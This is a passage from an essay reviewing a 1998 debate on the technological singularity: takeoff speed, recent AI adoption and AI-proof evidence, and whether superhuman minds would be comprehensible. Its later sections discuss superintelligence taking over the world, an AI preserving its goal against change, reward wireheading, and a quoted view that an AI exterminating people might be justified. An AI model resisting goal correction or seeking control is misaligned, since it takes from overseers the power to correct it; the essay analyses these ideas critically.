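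| | No nanotechnology | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| **No superintelligence** | Ordinary progress | Very fast progress, but no singularity |
| **Superintelligence** | Perhaps a singularity, with slower physical change | A singularity that could rebuild the Earth within days |

Vinge expected progress to level off in a world with only nanotechnology, and he identified this outcome with the golden age that Gunther Stent had predicted.

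Bostrom believed that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. Programmers could then develop a mind from scratch with neural networks or genetic algorithms, or upload outstanding human brains and run them faster. Bostrom's intuition was that the first approach would succeed within perhaps a few years, though he could not be sure. If designing the software proved very hard, the first superintelligences might be uploads. If uploading was also impossible, the singularity would have to wait until someone solved one of the two problems.

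More had made an exception for a world where full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came before superintelligence. He and Bostrom therefore disagreed mainly about what happens when superintelligence comes first. A superintelligence without nanotechnology would have to make its first molecular machines with ordinary equipment in other people's laboratories. Sandberg also noted that even advanced manufacturing needs time for reconfiguration, development and testing. Bostrom's only reason for thinking these steps would be quick was that a superintelligence would be directing them.

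This order now seems more likely. Neural networks have proved the successful approach to AI, as Bostrom thought they might, but they run on conventionally manufactured chips, and nobody has built a general assembler.

### Ideas that arrive faster than people can use them

In a message of 7 September, Finney suggested that new ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, because existing equipment and people's natural conservatism would slow adoption. He called the result "social shear", after the strain in a material when one layer slides past another. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and still others would try to hold society together.

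Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could carry out, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long been one of the limits on economic growth. This supports More's argument, because if ideas are already plentiful, a superintelligence that supplies more of them will not speed up growth much.

But the quality of the ideas also matters. Suppose an industry has 200 proposals a year and can carry out 100. If a superintelligence raises the number of proposals to 2,000, the industry can still carry out only 100, but it can choose the best 5% instead of the best half. The best proposals may also be easier to carry out, in which case the industry could carry out more than 100.

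Vinge made his argument about infrastructure in reply to Sandberg, who had asked whether rapid growth would widen the gaps between groups. In the past, Vinge wrote, advanced regions were sometimes at a disadvantage because they did not want to scrap their investment in obsolete equipment, while regions that were behind could adopt the newest kind without that loss. He doubted this would matter much over the next thirty years, because he expected an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure. New technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would be forced to adopt them, even if they had invested hugely in the old ones. He admitted that the owners of the old infrastructure might see this as an enormous disaster.

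### How quickly businesses have adopted AI

AI software is a reasonable test of Vinge's forecast because a company can start using it in an afternoon without replacing equipment. In the survey period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% of American firms reported using AI in some business function during the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

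AI use has been growing fast. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, based on a U.S. Census Bureau question that covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The Bureau broadened the question that November, so later, higher figures aren't comparable. Large firms are further ahead. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts figures released in October, which show that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI.

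This is much faster than the decades More described, but it does not look like forced adoption. Most firms had not used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. According to its published summary, 57% of adopters used AI in no more than three business functions.

Effects on productivity have been slower still. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

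The consulting firm McKinsey found the same gap between use and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents saw any effect on earnings, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. In the same survey, 12% of respondents were expanding agents in IT but only 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. This fits More's expectation that physical work would change most slowly.

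These surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and an unchanged share of firms reporting gains could hide larger gains at the firms that already had some. They also can't show whether firms are slow to adopt AI or the product is inadequate. If a retailer ignores AI because it isn't yet much use in a shop, we can infer little from that about how the retailer would treat a superintelligence.

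### More code, but not many more releases

Demirer and colleagues found more direct evidence of a bottleneck by following software through successive stages of production. Between 2022 and 2026, they studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before many people used such tools privately. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

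| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at almost every step towards the user. Data from four app marketplaces also show more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot show which.

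Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage mainly to the human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that the two combine only in fixed proportions. To see how strict this limit is, suppose that the two count equally at some stage, and that both start at 1. Let *x* be the work arriving from the AI and *h* the human effort. The stage's output is then

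*y* = 1/∛(1/(2*x*³) + 1/(2*h*³))

Raising *x* from 1 to 2.8 increases output by about 24%. Raising *x* to infinity increases it by only 26%, so further improvements in the AI's part would add almost nothing. This is More's argument in numerical form. But if *h* also rises to 2.8, output does too, which means the limit holds only while human effort stays scarce.

One weakness of the study is that developers chose when to adopt the tools, though the study matched them carefully and found no difference in trends beforehand. Another is that the data omit most software that companies write for their own use. The gains at the final stage have also grown as the tools improved. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and the agents that work alongside developers raised them by another 20%. The later tools did more of the work beyond writing code, which is how one would expect the bottleneck to ease.

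### When the new minds can build for themselves

The recent evidence comes from systems that do some tasks very well and leave the rest to people. It supports More's prediction for the period in which a superintelligence still depends on human reviewers, managers and customers. It is a poor guide to what happens later, because a true superintelligence could also review the code, run the company and decide what to build next.

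More's argument also assumes that there would be few such minds. He admitted that numbers mattered, but he did not consider how easily software can be copied. As Hanson later argued about machine workers, the first might be very expensive and later copies cheap. Thousands of copies could form their own companies and cooperate at their own speed. They could raise money by selling ordinary work to people, then trade mainly with one another. The slow organisations that More expected to hold them back would control less and less of what they needed.

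People would still control land, power stations and the law, at least at first, and they could refuse to cooperate. New minds would also need factories, which take time to build. But people's slowness as customers would matter less. App marketplaces suggest that people's attention limits the value of products made for them, but that limit does not apply to equipment that machines make for their own use.

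Once the new minds could produce their own chips, robots and energy, the remaining delay would depend on how fast that equipment could reproduce itself. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings. If factories and power stations doubled every year, this would take ten years, which would be a Surge by More's standards. If they doubled every month, it would take ten months. Molecular machines that doubled twice a day would need only five days, if they had enough energy and raw materials. Making the minds think a thousand times faster would then hardly matter unless it also shortened the doubling time.

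## Would the world afterwards be unknowable?

However quickly superhuman minds changed the world, Vinge thought that people could not know in advance what it would become. He had written of "an opaque wall across the future", and told an interviewer that things beyond it were "completely unknowable". People would be to the new minds what goldfish are to people, "permanently clueless". He never set the argument out step by step, but it seems to run like this:

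1. After the singularity, superhuman minds decide most of what happens.
2. Those minds are as far above people as people are above goldfish.
3. A mind that far below another can never understand it.
4. Nobody can know what a mind will do without understanding it.
5. People therefore cannot know what will happen after the singularity.

Nielsen doubted the first step because he thought the machines might not take over. Most of the other objections concern what it means to understand a mind and how much a person can know without understanding it.

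### A chess master's opponent

"Unknowable" covers at least four kinds of ignorance, and a person can have some without the others, as a beginner does when playing a chess master.

| What a person might not know | The beginner's position |
|---|---|
| What will happen | Knows that the master will almost certainly win |
| How the other mind works in general | Knows roughly that the master looks ahead and recognises patterns |
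| What it is thinking at the moment | Cannot see why the master moved the bishop |
| What its experience is like | Cannot imagine how the board looks to the master |

If the master's Elo rating is 800 points higher than the beginner's, his expected score is 99%, so a spectator who knows only the two ratings can confidently predict the result. But, like Deep Blue's programmers, the spectator can't predict the moves. If he could reliably predict the master's move in every position, he could play those moves himself and would be just as strong.

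Yudkowsky later called this combination "Vingean uncertainty". As a player becomes more capable, an onlooker becomes less able to predict its next action but better able to predict where its actions will lead.

The fourth step of the argument is therefore false as a general rule. But the spectator's forecast depends on knowing that the master wants to win. If the master had privately decided to lose, his moves would be just as hard to predict, and the forecast would be wrong. To predict superhuman minds this way, people would need to know those minds' goals, which Bostrom thought was possible.

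Bostrom did accept the goldfish comparison for the last kind of ignorance. Even if people knew that future minds would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, they might have no idea what that pleasure would feel like or which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it. He thought they could still predict many aspects of how those minds would behave and reason. This seems right, since beekeepers can predict much of what bees do without knowing what it is like to be a bee.

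### Is comprehension a ladder?

The goldfish comparison implies that comprehension comes in degrees, and that no creature can understand another far above it. Hanson thought the important division was between minds that can handle abstract ideas in general and minds that cannot. He argued that theories of language, logic and computation all include a similar sharp division between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and restricted systems, which can do vastly less.

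He suggested that human ancestors crossed the line when they acquired general language, perhaps to keep track of who had said what about whom in large tribes. Animals have impressive skills but can hardly abstract from their experience or tell others about it. Computers have general capabilities but, in 1998, had few useful skills. On this account, a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot understand anything abstractly, and the size of the gap between them has little to do with it.

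Once a mind is past this threshold, how well it understands another depends mainly on how much it knows about minds. Hanson (1998) thought people already knew a good deal. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message written that July, he described using the concepts of psychology and computer science to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds. With some effort, people could work out the strengths of each type, when someone would be able to build it, and which types competition would favour. The details would soon become too complicated to follow, so foresight would fade, as it usually does. For Vinge's claim to hold, the world would have to start producing creatures that nobody could now imagine before it had filled much of this zoo, and those creatures would have to be the ones that mattered.

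Hanson did not think this likely, though he admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality of human language". If the best account of the new minds needed concepts that nobody had yet developed, he expected people to develop them or learn them from someone else. He noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

The argument is a strong reply to the goldfish comparison but is weaker evidence that people would understand the new minds well. Hanson supported it by writing that even some very stupid computer systems can understand almost anything a person explains in enough detail. This is a weak sense of "understand", because a program can store the rules of a legal system and derive consequences from them without being able to tell which rules are important or why anyone wanted them. If people understood superhuman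 minds only that well, Vinge could reasonably say he had been right.

Hanson also argued that limits on the complexity one person can understand are not limits on humanity, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. Sullivan made a similar point when he described firms as superhuman minds. But a group can divide up the work of understanding something most easily when it is made of separate parts, as an airliner is because its designers had to share the work. A mind that could hold a whole design at once would have less need to divide it, so specialists might not be able to study its products one piece at a time.

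Another list member, James Ganong, compared people thinking about the singularity to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that they could say nothing meaningful about it. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion. He replied that understanding the adult world is a child's full-time job, and that nearly all children succeed, at which point they are called adults. But children succeed partly because their brains grow into adult brains and because adults spend years teaching them. His reply is therefore encouraging for people who expect to be enhanced or to have patient teachers, but it hardly applies to an unenhanced person whom the new minds ignore.

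### What insects know about people

In the first of the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney questioned a version of the comparison in which people are to posthumans as insects are to people. He noted that insects probably do not understand anything, so their failure to understand people proves little. A fair analogy would have to replace "understanding" with something insects do have. Finney suggested using their model of the world, which evolution has built into their behaviour.

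Finney thought that insects cope with people reasonably well by that standard. A butterfly treats a person as a possible threat and flies away. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so this model is detailed enough for the butterfly's needs. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without knowing anything about human society. Finney concluded that people might similarly predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to the full power of posthuman thought.

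His examples are biased because he chose insects that have done well. Others have lost their habitat to farming. A butterfly can predict what a person standing next to it will do, but not that people elsewhere have decided to plough its meadow, which may matter far more to its survival. Lice also had thousands of generations to adapt to people. Humans would have much less time to develop an accurate model of superhuman minds.

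However, Finney's test is good because it is based on whether a creature can predict what affects it, in terms it can use. A person who could not understand any superhuman thoughts might still know which places to avoid.

### Could a person emulate a superhuman mind?

Sullivan thought that every intelligent being could understand the same things, given enough time. He argued from the theory of computation, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to do the same, at least with pencil and paper. In a passage that Hanson quoted in his July message, Sullivan found the idea of an incomprehensible AI "a bit incoherent", because its believers rely on the theory of computation to show that a machine can think, then assume that the machine can do something beyond computation.

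In his formal comment, he imagined a being that found the most advanced theorems of the day obvious because they were wired into its brain, much as a number line may be wired into people's brains. Dogs probably have a number line too, he wrote, but they cannot abstract beyond its numbers as people have. He borrowed a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square contains all truths and a branching tree inside it contains the truths that can be derived step by step. The new being might start with every branch that people had reached and quickly explore several more layers, but a broad-minded person with enough time could follow it.

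Sullivan compared the gap to the difference between a computer with four kilobytes of memory and one with sixteen megabytes. He thought a difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence for anything that far above people.

The weak point is the assumption that a person who can carry out a procedure can also understand it. Suppose a chess program examines 200 million positions before it moves. A person who worked through one position a minute, day and night, would arrive at the same move after about 380 years. He could then prove that the move was best according to the program's rules, but he might have no idea why it was good. To see that, he would need a short explanation, such as that the move traps the queen. The theory of computation does not guarantee that one exists.

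Memory matters for the same reason. Sixteen megabytes is about four thousand times four kilobytes. Sullivan granted that there might be ideas whose parts would not all fit in a human mind. A person can store the parts on paper but still has to see how they relate, and can attend to only a few at once. So a difference in memory that is only quantitative in theory can, in practice, keep a person from ever understanding an idea.

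Sullivan partly anticipated this. In the July thread that Hanson answered, a message apparently also by Sullivan compared human understanding of a faster mind to an old processor trying to break codes that a new one changes every day. Detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it arrived, but it "would still be understanding". People have never been able to predict which possibilities would happen, so the message suggested that Vinge's real worry was being unable to imagine them at all. Nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving people for later revival.

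If Sullivan's argument works, it rules out minds that people could not understand even in principle, but not Vinge's milder claim that progress would become much harder to understand. Sullivan allowed that minds a thousand times faster might "swamp us all". He also noted that, awkwardly, he might never know if his thesis was wrong.

### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen argued that people can predict something about a future without understanding the minds in it at all. He wrote that an event is predictable if its possible outcomes are not equally likely. Nobody was certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but it was reasonable to give Bill Clinton a much better chance than Bob Dole. He thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions of this kind about a world dominated by AI.

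This is enough to refute Vinge's strongest wording, but it sets a very low standard. A forecaster who gives one outcome a 51% chance and another 49% meets it. "Equal probabilities" also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Humanity's chance of survival is 50% if the options are that it survives or does not, but 67% if they are that it survives in charge, survives as a dependant or does not survive.

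Nielsen's better argument was that science already excludes some futures, however clever the minds in them:

- Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Both therefore seem to be impossible.
- Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know certain pairs of quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum.
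- Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can classify all topological spaces, which are shapes considered without regard to stretching.
- Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states.

The last result impressed Nielsen because physicists noticed it only in 1982, although it follows from facts they had known since the 1920s. To prove it, suppose a machine turns state *a* into two copies, *aa*, and state *b* into *bb*. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn the combination *a* + *b* into *aa* + *bb*. Two true copies would be (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*), which is *aa* + *ab* + *ba* + *bb*. The machine's output lacks the two middle terms, so it is not two copies of *a* + *b*. Nielsen took the late discovery as evidence that people could find more limits on future technology by working out the consequences of theories they already have.

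Nielsen also found limits in computer science. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description specifies an enormous circuit, and the task is to find the circuit's output. A description a few hundred symbols long can specify a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ components, and a machine that evaluated a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Computer scientists have proved that no method is fast in every case. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers, but this seems too strong, because the standard proof applies to ordinary deterministic machines. Most researchers believe the same is true of quantum computers, and even of machines that make random choices, but nobody has proved it for either.

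The difference between a proven limit and a widely believed one matters here. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Researchers had long assumed it was true. If the disproof is correct, anyone who used the conjecture to say what a superintelligence could never do was mistaken.

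Nielsen conceded that limits like these were "arguably not so interesting". Someone could know that a mind cannot clone quantum states without knowing whether it will tolerate people. He was unsure how much people could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in the present world.

Limits support more specific predictions when combined with other assumptions. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that delay would feel like eighteen hours. Very fast minds spread around the planet would therefore have to do most of their thinking locally, and would probably resemble a community more than a single thinker. Bostrom combined the speed of light with a guess about motives to predict that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding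 at a substantial fraction of that speed. He therefore rejected Vinge's suggestion that the sky looks empty because advanced civilisations are too weird to interact with.

### Whether anyone could steer

Bostrom defined unpredictability as the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, however hard they try. His main objection was that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, since this created a mental block.

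This shows that nobody can consistently accept the claim and also give advice, as Vinge did in 1993 when he said that people might start the process under better conditions. The claim could still be true, because people might be unable to influence the future.

Steering the outcome also takes very little foresight. If an easy precaution raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 51%, it is probably worth taking, even though the result remains almost as uncertain as before. So a forecast that barely meets Nielsen's low standard can be useful if the stakes are high enough. We would have no reason to choose one action over another only if we knew so little that every action seemed equally likely to help or harm.

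### What Vinge kept and what he gave up

Vinge told Hanson that he did not have "any killer argument" against the idea that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in a general way, perhaps slowly. Several points gave him an intuition against it, but he admitted that some depended on guesses about what the new minds would be like, in particular on an analogy with distributed computer systems. He still supported the strong version because of this intuition, but the claim he was prepared to defend was the milder one in his second point.

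Vinge had also moved some way towards Hanson's view over the previous five or ten years. He now took seriously the idea of a superhuman whose self-aware part was no greater than a person's. It would be rather like a human with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Most of its work would happen outside its awareness, in an internal society of simpler agents like the one Marvin Minsky described in *The Society of Mind*. Vinge found this fairly easy to imagine, because people also depend on mental processes they are not aware of. He was amused that one of those processes is creativity, which people often cite as what separates them from machines.

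Such a mind would be easy to talk to but hard to understand. People can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how they do it. Similarly, the mind's self-aware part might honestly report that a design would work but be unable to explain why. A person could follow all its conscious thoughts and still learn very little about where its best ideas came from.

Vinge also thought Nielsen had shown that some clearly stated goals are unattainable. This contradicted a claim he recalled making somewhere, or giving to one of his characters, that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success. He told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers, though these no longer seemed starkly impossible to him.

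In the same reply to Nielsen, he suggested that people might not recognise the new creation as an intelligence at all, and might take it for another force of nature. Forces of nature are among the things people predict best, so even this seemingly most extreme form of unknowability might still allow prediction. Astronomers, for example, can forecast an eclipse centuries ahead without assuming that any intelligence is involved.

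Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the world after the singularity. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about it himself, though he did not quite rebuke them. He added that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

Hanson accepted the milder wording, along with Vinge's phrase about "styles of cognition possible to higher technologies that are radically different from ours", but remarked that Vinge "for some reason" still liked the word "unknowable". Hanson had won the main point, since Vinge now allowed that people could understand something about the new minds. The remaining argument was about how much they could understand, and neither man had a way to measure that.

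### Selves that merge and split

Vinge gave his most detailed picture of an unfamiliar world in "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", an essay he attached to his replies. He had written it for a British science fiction convention in 1996. He offered it as one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added a smiley to acknowledge the contradiction.

The essay begins with Vinge's view that evolution is only in small part the contest people commonly imagine, in which one creature succeeds at another's expense and the loser dies. Bacteria exchange genetic material directly, across a very wide range of types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. He compared the bacterial kingdom to a library holding some four billion years of solutions. Oxygen drove some kinds from the open surface almost two billion years ago, but they survive in hidden places, and their methods are not lost.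 The antibiotic resistance that doctors complain about draws on this library.

His second example was business corporations. They compete, and some fail, but few of the people in them die as a result, and the losers' knowledge often survives. Unlike bacteria, corporations vary enormously in size and can contain one another. They can also grow and shrink, so the boundary between one self and another keeps moving.

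Vinge then imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of superhuman power. A node would have a recognisable identity only while slow links separated it from the rest, and these separations would change constantly. Large minds would form to work on extremely complex problems, then break into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for work that needed mobility. Competition would be more like sharing, because the losers would continue to take part. He found this world frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, but thought it need not be cruel.

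Elsewhere Vinge had suggested that good and evil would no longer make sense without isolated minds joined by slow links. His example of corporations gives reason to doubt this. When one company absorbs another, it normally takes over the other's contracts and debts, and the law has rules for deciding who owes what when a company splits. People have therefore already extended the ideas of promise and responsibility to selves that merge and divide. Extending ideas such as death and consent would be much harder, because a company does not experience its own dissolution.

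The essay also counts against Vinge's strong claim. It describes how the new minds might be organised and gives a reason their boundaries would move. If the description is roughly right, people can understand such minds in general, though they would still not know what any particular mind was thinking, or what it is like for a self to merge with another.

### Proofs that people can check but not follow

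Yudkowsky told Hanson that unknowability could be a philosophical argument or "a cognitive fact". No such facts were available in 1998. Porter joked about this in the last published message, claiming that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin and could confirm that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

Mathematics now offers some evidence on this question. For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning. Now, once a person or AI system has written a proof in the programming language Lean, software can check that every step follows from earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they wanted to solve, but nobody has to understand the argument.

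OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a machine-made proof, in both written and Lean versions, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Mathematicians spent the next month trying to follow it. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen believes the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, anyone who carefully studied the paper was studying a different proof from the one the software checked.

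The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and grouped the results into 372 families. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. An advisory group of mathematicians was consulted on the release but did not endorse the findings. Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

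OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised fourteen others. People commonly make mistakes like these, which suggests that the unchecked results need the usual scrutiny.

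Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. The mathematics writer Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read one about a problem that had long interested him. He said he would have rejected it immediately as a journal reviewer, according to a Russian-language summary, 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Poor writing is a simpler explanation than superhuman depth. People write impenetrable papers too, and a better draft might make these manuscripts readable.

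A later result is a better test because experts have examined it more closely. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on a consistent mathematical foundation. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had confirmed that the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

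This looks much like the gap that Sullivan described. Each line of the code is simple enough for a person to check, but reading all of it at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about eight working years. The ideas are also partly familiar, since the proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine mainly did work that people could have done themselves.

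The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case for Sullivan. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version he understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He wrote that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

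Reports differ on what people have checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. According to the newspaper's other report, nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code states the real hypothesis. Both could be correct if the specialists checked only the code's logic.

Here one of the proof's authors can be confident that it is right without being able to explain it. That is close to what Vinge meant by less understandable progress, though the situation is not entirely new. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody could check all the cases by hand. But people had devised that proof and understood its plan, whereas in Alpöge's case part of the reasoning came from the machine.

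Alpöge says only that he does not yet understand the proof, and major proofs by people have also taken experts years to absorb. Mathematicians can also question the machine, which should help if Hanson's argument is right. If lecturers are teaching the proof to graduate students in ten years, understanding it will have been mostly a matter of time and effort, as Sullivan would have predicted. If mathematicians are by then building on many results that they can certify but not explain, Vinge's milder claim will have come true in at least one field.

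## Predicting the future from its makers' values, and who would dominate

In his comment, Bostrom denied that the world after the singularity would be unknowable and proposed a way to predict it. He expected superintelligences to have technology advanced enough to make the world conform to their values. Since people would create these minds or become them, people should be able to influence those values. Anyone who knew the makers' values could then roughly predict the world's future.

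### The track hypothesis

Bostrom's argument has four steps:

1. The makers of the first superintelligence give it the values they intend.
2. It keeps those values.
3. It becomes powerful enough to arrange matter however it likes.
4. It gradually turns all the matter it can reach into structures that contain as much as possible of what it values.

A forecaster would have to consider only the fairly small number of values that many of the most influential people would plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Each value has its own end state, which Bostrom called an attractor. He named the idea the "track hypothesis" because once events get onto a track, they continue inexorably to its end.

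Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, illustrated the idea with a story he called somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions emerges, A or B, with about equal probability. Its followers win local power and use drugs and implanted electrodes to keep that power and make converts. They come to dominate the Earth, then start filling the cosmos with whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that rotate trillions of copies of a prayer. Nobody could know beforehand which religion would win, but a forecaster could narrow the future to two possibilities.

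Some predictions hold on nearly every track. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space because a civilisation can get more of whatever it values by expanding. Expansion is also safer, since an aggressive neighbour would eventually reach a civilisation that stayed at home and use its planet as raw material. Machines that build copies of themselves at each star could do the colonising. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would cross the galaxy in about a million years. But the first reason applies only if more of what a civilisation values is always better, and Bostrom allowed that all superintelligences might discover the same good reason to stay at home.

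Other tracks would be harder to describe, even for someone who knew which value would prevail. Bostrom thought, for example, that people might be unable to picture a universe filled with pleasure.

Bostrom rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose a worthier goal. He wrote that this might be a law of human psychology, but that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many park benches as the universe's matter allowed, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one.

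His essay gives part of the reasoning. Suppose a machine can rewrite any part of itself, and its makers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. If it ultimately wants pleasure, it will ignore the physics and switch on the pleasure directly, but if it ultimately wants the problem solved, it has no reason to do this, because feeling pleased would not solve the problem. It should also avoid giving up that goal, since it would be less likely to solve the problem if it wanted something else. The argument assumes that the machine has a definite goal to protect, and it rules out only deliberate changes to that goal, not accidental ones.

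Maximising also makes small differences in values matter. Suppose the makers value both pleasure and knowledge, and each piece of matter can produce one unit of either. If every extra unit is worth as much as the last, the best universe is all pleasure when pleasure gets 51% of the weight, and all knowledge when it gets 49%. There are only two tracks, but a forecaster would need to know the makers' values very precisely to tell which one to expect. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount, the best universe devotes about 52% of its matter to pleasure in the first case and 48% in the second. Rough knowledge of the makers' values is then enough for a rough forecast, but the possible end states form a continuous range instead of a small set of tracks.

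The proposal assumes that the makers succeed in giving the superintelligence the values they intend. It also assumes that one set of values prevails, because if many agents kept competing, the world might end up in a state that none of them wanted.

### Whether the makers would get what they intended

Bostrom admitted that a superintelligence might accidentally acquire unintended values, but wrote that this presupposed "a serious mistake". He was more cautious in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he called it "a contentious topic" whether programming could guarantee that superintelligences would obey people or at least not harm them. If nothing could guarantee this, he expected that people would probably build them anyway.

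A city might fill the universe with park benches by mistake if it asked a machine to provide as many as possible and forgot to set a limit. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) makes this point with paperclips and well-meaning programmers who design the goal system badly. The example answers Bostrom's own question about why anyone would build such a machine.

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to choose a superintelligence's values at all. In his comment, he warned that an AI might reinterpret the words in any goal its programmers imposed. The goal "serve humans" is useless if "humans" can come to mean robots, or "serve" can come to mean exterminate. He added that an AI with imposed goals would carry on even if it began to reason badly.

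He proposed that programmers should instead leave the ultimate goal open. An AI would start with the interim goal of becoming more intelligent, on the grounds that a more intelligent mind could better work out what was objectively good and bring it about. Only logic would support this goal, so if the reasoning went wrong, the AI would lose the goal and become inert. His "Prime Directive" of AI was never to lie to an AI, and never to try to control it except with truthful logic.

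This is why he declared allegiance to the singularity over humanity. He did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. If they exterminated people, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that any sufficiently intelligent victim would agree. He acknowledged that this assumed moral questions have true answers, and that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary and depended on the observer.

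Part of the case was a wager, as Bostrom summarised it in a later discussion. Either objective values exist or they don't, and if they don't, nothing anyone does matters. Let *p* be the probability that they exist, and *V* the objective value of some action. The action's expected value is then

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0

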